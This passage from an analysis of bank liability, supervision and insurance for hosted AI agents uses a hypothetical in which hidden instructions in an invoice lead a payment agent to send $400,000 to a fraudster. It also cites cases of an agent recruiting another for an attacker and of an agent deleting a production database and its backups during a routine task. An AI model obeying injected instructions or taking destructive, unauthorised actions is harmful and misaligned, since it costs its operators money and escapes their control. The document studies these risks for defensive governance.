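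| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, with mandatory human approval and limited sensitive data | Summaries for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees, internal productivity tools |

The invoice agent belongs in Tier 1. First Interstate's loan-entry agent is harder to place, because its tier depends on what it may write to the core system and whether someone approves each record. Boulder Dam's reporting agent shows another difficulty. It changes nothing, which suggests a low tier, but it reads account data, which rules out Tier 4 and may be too sensitive for Tier 3. (The OCC does not supervise credit unions, so this is only an illustration.)

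An agent can also move up a tier without any change to its model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors in the method: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance. If the bank first lets the invoice agent only prepare payments and later lets it send them, at least the agent's autonomy and the reversibility of its actions change. A bank that reviews an agent only at purchase would miss these changes.

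The OCC warns against reducing the human reviewer's role to "a nominal click", and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. For the invoice agent, the clerk would need to see that the account is new, because the supplier's name and the amount both look right.

#### Prompt injection

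The OCC names prompt injection among the attacks that examiners may consider and, according to Steptoe, is particularly concerned about agents that can reach sensitive information or execute transactions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. This fits experiments such as OMNI-LEAK, in which the agents stayed within their permissions. An examiner who checked only whether each agent had a valid credential would have found nothing wrong.

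The suggested controls include minimal permissions, rate limits, automatic circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallback procedures. A rate limit on payments would not stop a single $400,000 transfer, though it might stop a second one. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC suggests that a bank may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This idea is more useful for the invoice agent, because if its approved purpose is to pay known accounts, ordinary code can block any change of account without deciding whether the invoice is genuine.

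#### Vendors and fourth parties

Most banks will buy their agents, and the OCC recognises that ordinary service agreements and security reviews may not cover the risks. An article in the National Law Review (2026) lists matters that the framework encourages banks to consider:

- How far can the provider's agents get into the bank's systems and customer data, and can the bank see what they do there?
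- Does the contract assign responsibility for a model's errors and the resulting harm to customers?
- Must the vendor give notice before it materially changes a model or an AI function?
- Does the bank have enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or end the use of the system?

The question about notice is especially relevant to agentOS, which routes tasks among several models. A bank that has not heard about a change will not know to repeat its injection tests. Existing suppliers can also add AI to a product that the bank approved years earlier as ordinary software.

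A bank that outsources hosting generally remains accountable for the risks. The National Law Review extends this reasoning to fourth parties, so a bank may have to answer for a model developer with which it has no contract. This is demanding, but shifting accountability to whichever company ran the faulty component would be worse, because a bank could then reduce its own accountability by adding suppliers.

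#### How much force the framework has

The OCC says that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the wording is largely permissive, saying that banks "may" document something or "could" consider it. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and plans regular updates.

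A bank could therefore ignore every suggestion without breaking a rule. Examiners can still raise a weakness under existing law, but the threshold for a formal criticism, called a matter requiring attention, has also changed. Crowell & Moring explains that under OCC and FDIC standards in effect since 2 November 2026, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk.

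The $400,000 invoice fraud might not reach that threshold at a bank with $10 billion in assets, because it equals only 0.004% of them. The same weakness could look more serious if the agent had permission to send $50 million, and the examiner would not have to wait for a loss. But the examiner would first have to learn what the agent's credential allows, either from the bank or by discovering it independently.

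### DORA in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and binds banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial entities. It regulates their use of information and communication technology (ICT) services. That category is broad enough to include a hosted orchestration layer, although DORA does not single out AI agents.

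Under Article 28, a financial entity that uses an outside ICT provider remains fully responsible for its obligations under DORA and financial services law. It must keep a register of its ICT contracts and report major incidents. So if the bank with the invoice agent were in Frankfurt, its supervisor would hold the bank responsible, much as the OCC would in the United States.

#### Required contract terms

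DORA goes further than the American guidance by prescribing parts of the contract. Every ICT contract must describe the service, state whether the provider may subcontract important parts of it, and name the regions where the provider delivers the service and processes data. It must also cover data protection, the return of data, service levels, and notice periods for termination. When an incident affects the service, the provider must help the financial entity at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance.

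If the service supports a critical or important function, the provider must also accept measurable performance targets, report developments that could materially affect the service, test its contingency plans and take part in certain security tests. The contract must give the financial entity and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and include a transition period so that the entity can leave without disrupting its business.

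A function is critical or important if, for example, its disruption would materially impair the entity's financial performance or the continuity of its services. Handling customers' payments clearly qualifies. Paying the bank's own renovation bills may not, because staff could pay them by hand for weeks. The stronger audit rights might therefore not apply to the invoice agent, even though it can lose a large sum in one transfer. DORA's test, like the American incident rule, works better for services that stop than for agents that keep running and do the wrong thing.

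These terms do not establish who pays for losses caused by a deceived agent. DORA requires the contract to set out the parties' rights and obligations, but it does not ban liability caps or require the provider to compensate the bank for such losses.

#### Direct oversight of critical providers

DORA also lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate ICT providers as critical to the whole financial sector. One of the authorities then becomes the provider's lead overseer and can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a provider rejects the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial entities suspend or end their use of the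 service.

The first list, from November 2025, has nineteen companies. It includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell platforms for running agents, and FIS, the core supplier that is building an agent with Anthropic. It includes no company known mainly as a model developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic are absent, and Fiserv and ServiceNow are not on it either. The authorities designated these companies for their general importance as suppliers, not for their agents, and designation does not certify any product.

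The overseers can still learn something about a model developer through a designated cloud provider, for example by asking how AWS manages the models it offers on Bedrock, but they would learn much less than by inspecting the developer. The authorities review the list of designated providers annually, partly using the registers that financial entities submit, so a developer could qualify later if enough of those entities depend on it.

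### What vendors promise in their contracts

Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate with banks, but some publish standard terms. Two useful examples are the 2025 versions of the AWS customer agreement and OpenAI's agreement for business customers. Both companies revise their terms, and a large bank may have negotiated different ones.

Both agreements generally cap liability at the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. AWS counts only payments for the service that caused the claim. Both also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, with some exceptions. To recover anything, the customer still has to show that the company broke the contract or is liable for another reason.

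The customer is responsible for activity under its account. AWS applies this even if a third party acts without permission, unless AWS's breach caused the activity. It also expects customers to configure its services properly. OpenAI makes customers responsible for judging whether a model's output suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate. Under these terms, the customer would probably be responsible for a payment that an agent makes with a valid credential after reading a false invoice. This is consistent with AWS's shared-responsibility terms, which make customers responsible for preventing prompt injection.

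AWS's and OpenAI's standard promises on incidents and audits cover different risks from the one in the invoice case. Both companies' data-protection terms promise notice without undue delay after a breach of their security exposes customer data, and both rely largely on independent auditors' reports to show that their controls work. In that case, no data has leaked and neither company's security controls have failed. An auditor's report on data-centre access or encryption would not help the bank find out why the agent changed the account.

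A warranty that the service works as documented may not help either. ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents were behaving as intended when one agent recruited another for an attacker. A customer with such a warranty would have to argue that documented behaviour was a defect.

#### Terms that fit an agent better

Mayer Brown advises banks to specify in the contract what the agent may do, which data and accounts it may use, and when it must stop and ask a person. The firm's example is a customer-service agent that may answer questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. This advice is for clients and goes beyond what the OCC requires.

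In the invoice agent's contract, the vendor could promise that the agent will never pay an account that a bank employee has not confirmed. The bank could then prove a breach from the payment record, without showing that the vendor's model or filters were unreasonably weak. The vendor would also have a reason to enforce the rule in code, since it could not honestly promise that the model would always follow it.

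Mayer Brown accepts that for higher-risk uses, the parties may limit remedies to material violations if the vendor reports every action outside the agent's authority. This seems fair, because a wrong payment of $50 is not worth a lawsuit, but a report of it could warn the bank before a wrong payment of $400,000. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests an AI addendum that also covers downstream AI providers, cooperation in investigations, audit rights and liability for harmful actions.

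### Can a small bank negotiate?

The common claim that small institutions have to accept whatever their vendors offer has official support. A 2023 US Treasury report on cloud services found that financial institutions, particularly smaller ones, had limited bargaining power with the few large providers. Interagency guidance from the same year also acknowledges that negotiation can be difficult. In that case, a bank should understand the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it, find another supplier or do the work itself.

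A bank on a Fiserv core has more leverage before it signs or renews the core contract than when it adds agentOS halfway through.

But the claim is too broad. The guidance mentions that banks can negotiate as a group, for example through a consortium. In the European Union, even a small bank can point to the terms DORA requires, and the large cloud providers have prepared standard DORA addenda for financial customers. A provider that has written such terms for European customers cannot easily argue that they are impossible elsewhere, although it may still refuse.

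Some terms are also much cheaper for a vendor to grant than others. Exporting logs, announcing model changes and publishing a list of network addresses cost little more for a thousand banks than for one. A higher liability cap, however, adds to the vendor's possible loss with each additional bank, particularly if one fault could affect all of them. A small bank will therefore probably do better asking for information and technical limits than for a higher cap. Most signed contracts are confidential, so there is little public evidence of what small banks obtain.

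### Who answers for the injected invoice

In this example, the vendor runs the invoice agent on AWS with OpenAI's model, and the bank pays the vendor $60,000 a year. The contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees and contains no promise about confirmed accounts. The table gives the probable answers for an American bank under the rules and standard terms described above.

| Company | Had to prevent it? | Answers to a supervisor? | Pays? |
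|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, by limiting the agent's authority and checking new accounts | Yes, for the whole activity | The full $400,000 at first |
| Hosting vendor | Only as far as the contract says, but only it can configure the filters | Possibly, if the agencies examine it as a bank service company | At most $60,000, if the bank proves a breach |
| AWS | It secures the cloud, while its customer (the vendor) must handle injection | Not for this payment | Probably nothing |
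| Model developer | It makes the model more resistant but does not guarantee that it is immune | Not for this payment | Probably nothing |

#### Prevention

The bank and the vendor could each have stopped the payment. The vendor could have switched on a filter for injected instructions, which might have caught the hidden text. The bank could have required an employee to phone the contractor on a number already on file before any change of account. Finance departments have long used this check against ordinary invoice fraud. It is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on how the model responds to the invoice.

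The contract determines whether the vendor had a duty to switch on the filter. If it only lists filters as an available feature, each company may have assumed that the other would configure them. The bank should find out who is responsible before the agent goes live, because after a loss both companies have a reason to read the contract in their own favour.

#### Supervision

The bank answers to its supervisor. The OCC could ask why a Tier 1 agent was able to change an account without approval, but it could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken. In the European Union, the bank would be fully responsible under DORA and might have to report the fraud as a major incident, depending on its effects. AWS answers to its lead overseer for its own risk management, but that oversight is unlikely to address one vendor's missing filter on one bank's agent.

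#### Payment

The bank loses the money unless someone freezes the fraudster's account quickly. Even if the bank proves the vendor broke the contract, the cap limits its claim to $60,000, or 15% of the loss, and the bank or its insurer bears the other $340,000. If the bank still owes the real contractor for the renovation, it has to pay that bill as well.

The cap matters even more if the same invoice deceives agents at 200 of the vendor's customers. With identical fees and losses, they would lose $80 million together, and the caps would limit the vendor's total liability to $12 million. Removing the caps would not guarantee full compensation, because the vendor might be unable to pay $80 million. Customers would do better with a payment limit that keeps each loss small.

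A payer can rarely recover stolen money from the bank that received it. Under American commercial payment law, that bank can generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the name belongs to someone else. European rules offer better protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch. The fraudster's account would probably trigger the warning, unless it had been opened under a similar name. But the warning only helps if ordinary code then stops the payment, because an agent that has just read that the finance director approved the new account may continue despite the warning.

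The position changes if the agent belongs to a hospital that banks elsewhere. The hospital's bank receives a payment order that passes the agreed security check, such as a digital signature. If that check is commercially reasonable and the bank acts in good faith, American law generally treats the order as the hospital's own. The hospital then bears the loss, and the same cap limits its claim against the agent's vendor.

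### Banks and their customers' own agents

In October 2026 several large American institutions faced the opposite problem, agents that neither they nor their vendors had supplied. Meta had launched a personal assistant called Muse a few weeks earlier, and customers could give such an assistant their banking passwords. The law firm Hunton (2026) describes four responses:

| Institution | Response | What customers can still do |
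|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside customers' accounts | Share read-only data through open-banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorized agents that try to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Use Schwab's own assistant, with controlled access for outside agents in development |
| Citigroup | Said on 16 October that it does not let outside agents log in or transact | Share limited read-only data through some providers |
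| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms, effective 24 November, that allow agents at the customer's own risk | Use an agent, but every transaction it initiates counts as authorized by the customer |

Hunton's text mentions four hard blocks at one point, but its details show only three, because Wells Fargo shifts the risk by contract instead. JPMorgan uses a hard block and also shifts the risk by contract. Under its terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything the agent does.

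The banks have a good security argument. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, and the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer or keep a separate record of the agent's actions. AWS has tried to solve this problem inside its own platform with tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

The banks also have a commercial motive. Customers' agents could move money from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%. Hunton cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security argument may still be right, but the motive is a reason to watch whether the banks eventually offer a safe connection that can also move money. JPMorgan has given no date for direct access by agents. Hunton advises banks to consider an approved route with separate permissions and limits for each agent, and a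 working way for customers to revoke access.

Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for whatever their connected agents do, even if an agent misunderstands an instruction or follows one from a stranger. Vendors' terms place much the same responsibility on banks. A bank is better placed than a household to accept such a clause because it can employ specialists, test the agent and ask for changes to the contract. A Wells Fargo customer can only accept the terms or do without an agent.

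American law gives consumers some protection that banks lack in their own vendor contracts. Regulation E limits consumers' liability for unauthorized electronic transfers, and the law behind it does not allow a contract to waive these rights. Crowell & Moring concludes that giving an agent access does not by itself settle whether a disputed transfer was authorized.

The existing rules support both sides. If a consumer gives a card or password to a relative who then spends too much, the transfers generally count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Wells Fargo could argue that an agent is like the relative. But a transfer by someone who obtained the card or password through fraud is unauthorized. If a hidden line on a web page makes the customer's agent pay a stranger, the stranger has used the customer's access without holding the password, and the rules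 do not clearly cover this. A small clinic whose agent paid the same stranger from a business account could not rely on Regulation E.

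## Insurance and loss estimates: why the exposure is seldom quantified

A bank that can recover at most $60,000 of a $400,000 loss from its vendor has to bear the rest or insure it. To choose sensibly, it needs to know roughly how often such losses happen and how large they are. Few institutions seem to have estimated this for their AI agents, but the evidence is indirect because the published figures cover cyber risk or suppliers in general.

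### How many institutions put a figure on the risk

Many institutions do express cyber risk in financial terms. BizTechReports' *AI is now the leading cybersecurity investment priority* (2025), a repost of a release by the consultancy PwC, reports that half of the organisations surveyed do so to a significant or large extent. FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026) found that 27% of 400 respondents worked at organisations that use FAIR, one method for doing this, and 31% at organisations that plan to. The institute promotes this method, and its survey left out organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees or no cyber risk management, so the share among small banks and utilities is probably lower.

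Estimates of supplier risk are more relevant to hosted agents. In the same survey, 44% quantified third-party risk with a mixture of financial and other measures. *Half of banks use scenarios to set third-party Pillar 2 capital*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that 11 of 22 banks use figures from supplier loss scenarios when they assess their Pillar 2 capital, which covers risks that the standard minimum misses. Such scenarios could include a hosted agent, but the result does not show how many do.

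Some estimates may also exist in private. ORX, an operational risk association, has a library of loss scenarios from over 75 banks and insurers, according to its *Reference Scenario Portfolio*. ORX's *Operationalising AI risk governance* (2026) surveyed more than 30 financial institutions about generative AI, including agents, but only members and subscribers can read it. Institutions seem to publish few estimates of agent losses, but they may make more than they publish.

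### The basic model and its missing inputs

The simplest loss model multiplies two numbers:

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

If each false entry cost $400,000, the hypothetical bank that expected 0.05 false entries a year from 50 injected emails would lose an average of $20,000 a year. With 5,000 emails, it would lose an average of $2 million a year.

Banks have often estimated such losses from their own past losses. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim objects that this approach only looks backward, and that nobody would sensibly model credit risk from past write-offs alone. He and his colleagues developed a method that separates exposure, occurrence and impact. If a bank has 20 agents that can pay suppliers, each agent has a 0.5% chance of fraud per year, and the average loss is $400,000, the expected yearly loss is 20 × 0.005 × $400,000,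 or $40,000. The method suits new technology better because it doesn't need a history of losses, but someone still has to supply the three numbers.

The number of agents is already uncertain. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. ServiceNow's survey, which asked about unregistered agents in production, gave only 29%, so the measured size of the problem depends heavily on the question. If the bank above had overlooked five agents with the same permissions, its estimate should have been $50,000. Only 21% of the Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody uses may still have a working payment credential.

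Attempted attacks on agents are harder to count than the agents themselves, and laboratory success rates do not show how often attacks are attempted. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a SANS Institute survey in which 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year. That figure includes AI-enabled attacks on any target, not just AI agents, and does not separate confirmed attacks from suspected ones.

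Incident records often omit the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. A bank in this position might record the $400,000 payment as a clerk's mistake. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that many banks also have no regular way to report AI model failures.

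The vendor's architecture determines how many customers one fault can affect. In the Drift breach, for example, an intruder could collect many customers' tokens in one place. A bank would need to know whether its agent vendor stores tokens the same way, and whether its other vendors rely on the same cloud or model. In the FAIR Institute survey, 21% of respondents named inadequate data about third parties' controls as a challenge.

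Even a good estimate becomes outdated when the vendor changes the model or its instructions. According to the World Economic Forum, 40% of organisations review the security of AI tools periodically, 24% review it only once, and about a third have no process for checking it before deployment. A bank could therefore record the model version beside each estimate.

### When one vendor's failure reaches every bank

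Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance a year of losing $2 million through an agent. Each bank's expected annual loss is $20,000, so the expected total is $20 million. That total is the same whether the losses occur independently or all at once because of one vendor, but actual losses vary far more from year to year in the second case.

The standard deviation measures this variation. For independent losses, it is $2 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $6.3 million. If one vendor's failure causes all the losses, it is $2 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $199 million.

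| Arrangement | Expected yearly total | Standard deviation | Chance of a year without losses | Loss from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks fail independently | $20 million | $6.3 million | 0.004% | $2 million |
| Ten independent vendors with 100 banks each | $20 million | $63 million | 90% | $200 million |
| One vendor with all 1,000 banks | $20 million | $199 million | 99% | $2 billion |

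Real risks would come from both the banks and the vendor. If half of each bank's 1% came from its own mistakes and half from the shared vendor, the standard deviation would still be about $141 million. Better controls at the banks would therefore do little to reduce losses in the worst year.

An insurer that covered all 1,000 banks would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss from the shared vendor, but it would need $2 billion in the year the vendor failed. If keeping that money available cost 8% a year, the insurer would have to charge each bank $160,000 a year for it, eight times the bank's expected annual loss. Reinsurance and limits on each policy can reduce this cost, but the insurer first has to know which of its customers share a vendor.

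Each bank has a 1% chance of losing $2 million in every row of the table, so a single bank cannot see the correlation in its own figures. The correlation matters mainly to insurers, supervisors and anyone else who depends on several banks at once. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) argues that frontier AI has made banks' cyber risks correlated, where they were once separate, and that supervisors should treat them as a risk to the whole system. The arithmetic shows why correlation would matter, but it doesn't measure how strong the correlation between real banks is.

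### What past claims can tell an insurer

Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* uses the company's cyber insurance claims from January 2024 to June 2026. Its clients have an average yearly revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of agents. It traced 85.3% of its losses to attackers deceiving people, and suspects that AI has made such deception more convincing.

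The report also contains enough data for the basic model. The loss per policy is the number of claims per policy times the share of claims that led to a loss times the average loss. For the first half of 2024, this is 0.496 × 0.063 × $846,000, or about $26,400. The last column is this result multiplied by the share of losses that began with a vendor.

| Half-year | Loss per policy | Vendors' share | Vendor-related loss per policy |
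|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $26,400 | 81.5% | $21,500 |
| Second half of 2024 | $25,200 | 15.8% | $4,000 |
| First half of 2025 | $19,300 | 33.5% | $6,500 |
| Second half of 2025 | $12,200 | 4.2% | $500 |
| First half of 2026 | $7,300 | 2.3% | $170 |

The latest figures will rise as open claims develop. Even so, an insurer that priced vendor risk using figures from the first half of 2026 would charge less than a hundredth of what it would have needed two years earlier. Resilience attributes the lower share to the absence of a widespread event, not to lower exposure. It contrasts 2026 with the 2024 attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. Such attacks interrupted many clients' business for weeks and led to individual claims of tens of millions of dollars.

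#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

The outage occurred in the second half of 2024, when Resilience's vendor-related loss per policy was less than a fifth of that in the previous half-year. The number of crashed computers was therefore a poor guide to this insurer's losses. One probable reason is the waiting period, the number of hours a service must be down before a policy pays for lost business. In 2026 a data-theft attack took the learning platform Canvas offline at an important time in the academic year, but the outage ended within common waiting periods and Resilience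 received no claims for lost business.

When an event has too little history to estimate losses from, insurers can use a scenario model. They assume an outage of a certain length, count the policyholders that depend on the failed company, and calculate what each policy would pay. If 300 insured banks each lost $50,000 an hour in a 24-hour outage and had a ten-hour waiting period, the insurer would pay $210 million. The insurer would pay nothing for an eight-hour outage, though the banks would lose $120 million.

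This model works for an update that stops the agents. If an update instead left them running with wrong instructions, the loss would grow until someone noticed. If the agents at each of the 300 banks sent $20,000 a day to wrong accounts, the loss would be $6 million after one day and $60 million after ten. Resilience compares the possible spread of an automated change made by agents to that of the CrowdStrike outage, and warns that the change could reach further.

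#### Losses that claims data can miss

A lack of claims does not prove a lack of losses, because policyholders bear small losses themselves and insurers do not pay for business lost during outages that end within the waiting period. Resilience classifies losses by origin, such as social engineering, governance, a vendor or a vulnerability. An investigator might file a loss from a fraudulent invoice under social engineering without discovering that the invoice had deceived an AI agent rather than a person. *Operational Risk*, a summary page for Risk.net's benchmarking studies, reports that banks insure against cyber risk but rarely claim.

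### Exclusions and AI cover

Older liability policies may cover losses from AI simply because they do not exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. *End Silent AI*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, compares it to cyber risk, which traditional policies also covered silently until insurers added exclusions and began to sell separate cyber insurance.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

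| Form | Harm it excludes | Coverage it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use Verisk's generative AI exclusions. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked for tools to deal with the risk. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that they have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. It is hard to tell how many have done so, and in July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the company's exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer,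 had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions and expected rapid adoption.

The new forms probably change little for the bank with the $400,000 invoice. A general liability policy would be unlikely to cover the payment even without them, because it injured nobody and damaged no property. The forms matter more to the waterworks. If a deceived agent's proposal doubled the chlorine and people fell ill, they could claim for bodily injury, and an insurer whose policy included CG 40 47 could refuse to pay. The opinion article in American Banker warns that the insurance institutions counted on for AI liability may no longer exist. That warning is fair for injuries but less so for a bank's own lost money.

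In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion, covering liability from practically any use or development of AI, for three other kinds of policy. One of these is errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a company's professional service harms a client. A bank should therefore ask about its vendor's insurance as well as its own. If the vendor's policy has such an exclusion, the vendor might not have the money to pay a large claim, even if the contract sets a high liability cap.

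Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI-related losses. Fenwick finds that exclusions are more common so far, but McMullin expects some insurers to charge an extra premium for the risk instead. Almost every business uses AI, so a policy that excludes it entirely may be hard to sell. Lam argues that exclusions are useful too, because an underwriter who cannot exclude one risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. An insurer can also do both by excluding AI from the general policy and selling AI cover separately.

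Whether affirmative cover pays for a loss involving an agent depends heavily on the policy's wording. One policy might pay only when a fraudster deceives an employee, but in the invoice case the fraudster deceived only an agent. Another might require unauthorised access, but the agent used a valid credential. McMullin knows of no leading court case on the new exclusions, so an institution should ask its insurer to confirm in writing how the policy treats a deceived agent.

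### What the surveys and the framework comparison measure

#### The 65% figure

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of the 418 respondents reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. This is probably the most quoted figure on agent incidents. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data.

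"Agent-related" could describe an attack, a mistake or an outage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The deletion would count as an agent-related incident, although nobody attacked the company.

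The Alliance also reports that 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, these are shares of the respondents with an incident, so about 23% of all respondents would have reported a financial loss. IT Brew wrote that 65% had an incident resulting in data exposure, disruption and financial losses, which makes the result sound much worse because it suggests that all 65% had all three.

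Every incident that respondents reported had a material business impact. This is surprising, because most organisations have many minor security incidents. Perhaps respondents mentioned only the serious ones, or the questionnaire led them to name some harm.

A second survey, published the same month and commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, gave a lower figure. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent. The 18-point gap probably comes mostly from different questions or respondents, since the first survey's margin of error would be about five percentage points with a random sample.

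Neither percentage can replace the missing numbers in a loss model. If incidents happened independently and at the same rate everywhere, and 65% of organisations had at least one in a year, the average would be about 1.05 per organisation. The Alliance's published results do not give an average cost per incident, and under these assumptions the expected yearly loss per organisation would be $1,050 at $1,000 per incident or $1.05 million at $1 million. The results do not contradict Resilience's claims data, because an organisation can lose some money through an agent's mistake without an attack or an insurance claim.

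#### Coverage of 16 security frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they address 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The best one, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), reached 65.3% coverage, a figure similar to the previous one but with an entirely different meaning. The frameworks were weakest on threats from agents' unpredictable behaviour, followed by data leakage.

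Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, which an expert certified in agentic AI then reviewed. They organised the result into 193 main threats in nine categories and scored each framework on every threat, using a three-point scale. Other experts might have removed or combined different threats, which would change the percentages.

The paper also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. This is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 65.3%, unless the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum of three. On a scale from one to three, that calculation would give 33% to a framework that covered nothing.

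The number of threats a framework covers also does not measure how much a bank could lose. A framework could address 192 of the threats and omit the one that empties a bank's account, or describe every threat perfectly and prevent nothing because the bank never followed it. The comparison is useful for finding gaps in a security plan, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

### Who would calculate, and is a bad figure worse than none?

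Institutions have limited reason to calculate these losses. The OCC's risk tiers do not require a dollar amount. American Banker's *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline*, an opinion article, argues that American measures of operational risk are coming to rely more on formulas based on the past and less on scenarios. Such a formula gives a new agent no weight until it has caused a loss. *Operational Risk* adds that accountability for AI risk is fragmented at banks, so it may also be unclear who should make the estimate.

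Vendors know more about the shared systems but have reasons to keep that information confidential. A public description of the token vault would help attackers, and a list of the customers that share it would worry those customers. The security concern is valid, but it does not prevent vendors from informing supervisors or insurers in confidence.

A wrong loss estimate can do harm because it looks precise, which a label such as "critical" does not. According to the American Banker article on model risk, banks' models before the 2008 crisis underestimated correlations and "confidently produced wrong results". An estimate for a hosted agent could mislead a bank in the same way. If the bank saw an expected loss of $20,000, it might decide that phone checks on new accounts were not worthwhile, even though the email count behind the figure was a guess.

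But an agent that can lose $50,000 and one that can lose $50 million may both be labelled critical, and a bank with money for one new control needs to know which is which. Resilience tells finance chiefs that only a quantified answer will convince their boards. FAIR Institute's *Why Cyber Risk Quantification Is Essential in Today’s Risk Landscape* gives the example of a $500,000 investment in identity management that reduces expected yearly losses by millions. Both organisations promote quantification, and the FAIR Institute's example is only as reliable as its loss estimate.

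A range can avoid much of the false precision and still help with a decision. For the invented bank, the expected loss is between $20,000 and $2 million a year. Suppose phone checks cost $15,000 a year and prevent 90% of that loss. They would save between $18,000 and $1.8 million, so they are worth the cost even at the lowest estimate. A $500,000 system with the same effect would pay for itself within a year only if the expected loss were towards the upper end of the range, so the bank should try to narrow the range before buying it.

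The bank also needs no information about attackers to calculate the most an agent could lose. If the agent can send five payments an hour of up to $400,000 each, and staff check the account every four hours, it could send $8 million before anyone noticed. Halving either the payment limit or the time between checks would reduce this to $4 million. This maximum is the best figure to start with because it depends on settings the bank can verify. It doesn't measure how likely the loss is, and it holds only if software outside the model enforces the limits.

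### Reporting rules that could supply data

Several rules already require reports of serious incidents. Some could provide part of the data on losses from AI agents, though none was designed to measure those losses.

| Rule | What it could supply | Main gap for agent losses |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, for EU financial companies | Major ICT incidents and, on a supervisor's request, estimated yearly costs and losses from them | Smaller losses, and frauds that nobody classifies as an ICT incident |
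| NIS2, for EU energy, health, water and other sectors | Significant incidents, with the likely root cause in the final report | The agent's part, if investigators miss it |
| The 36-hour rule for American banks | Early notice of serious disruptions | Agents that keep working but make wrong payments |
| The American incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure of 2022 (CIRCIA), which CISA implements | Substantial cyber incidents across many sectors | Mistakes without an attacker |
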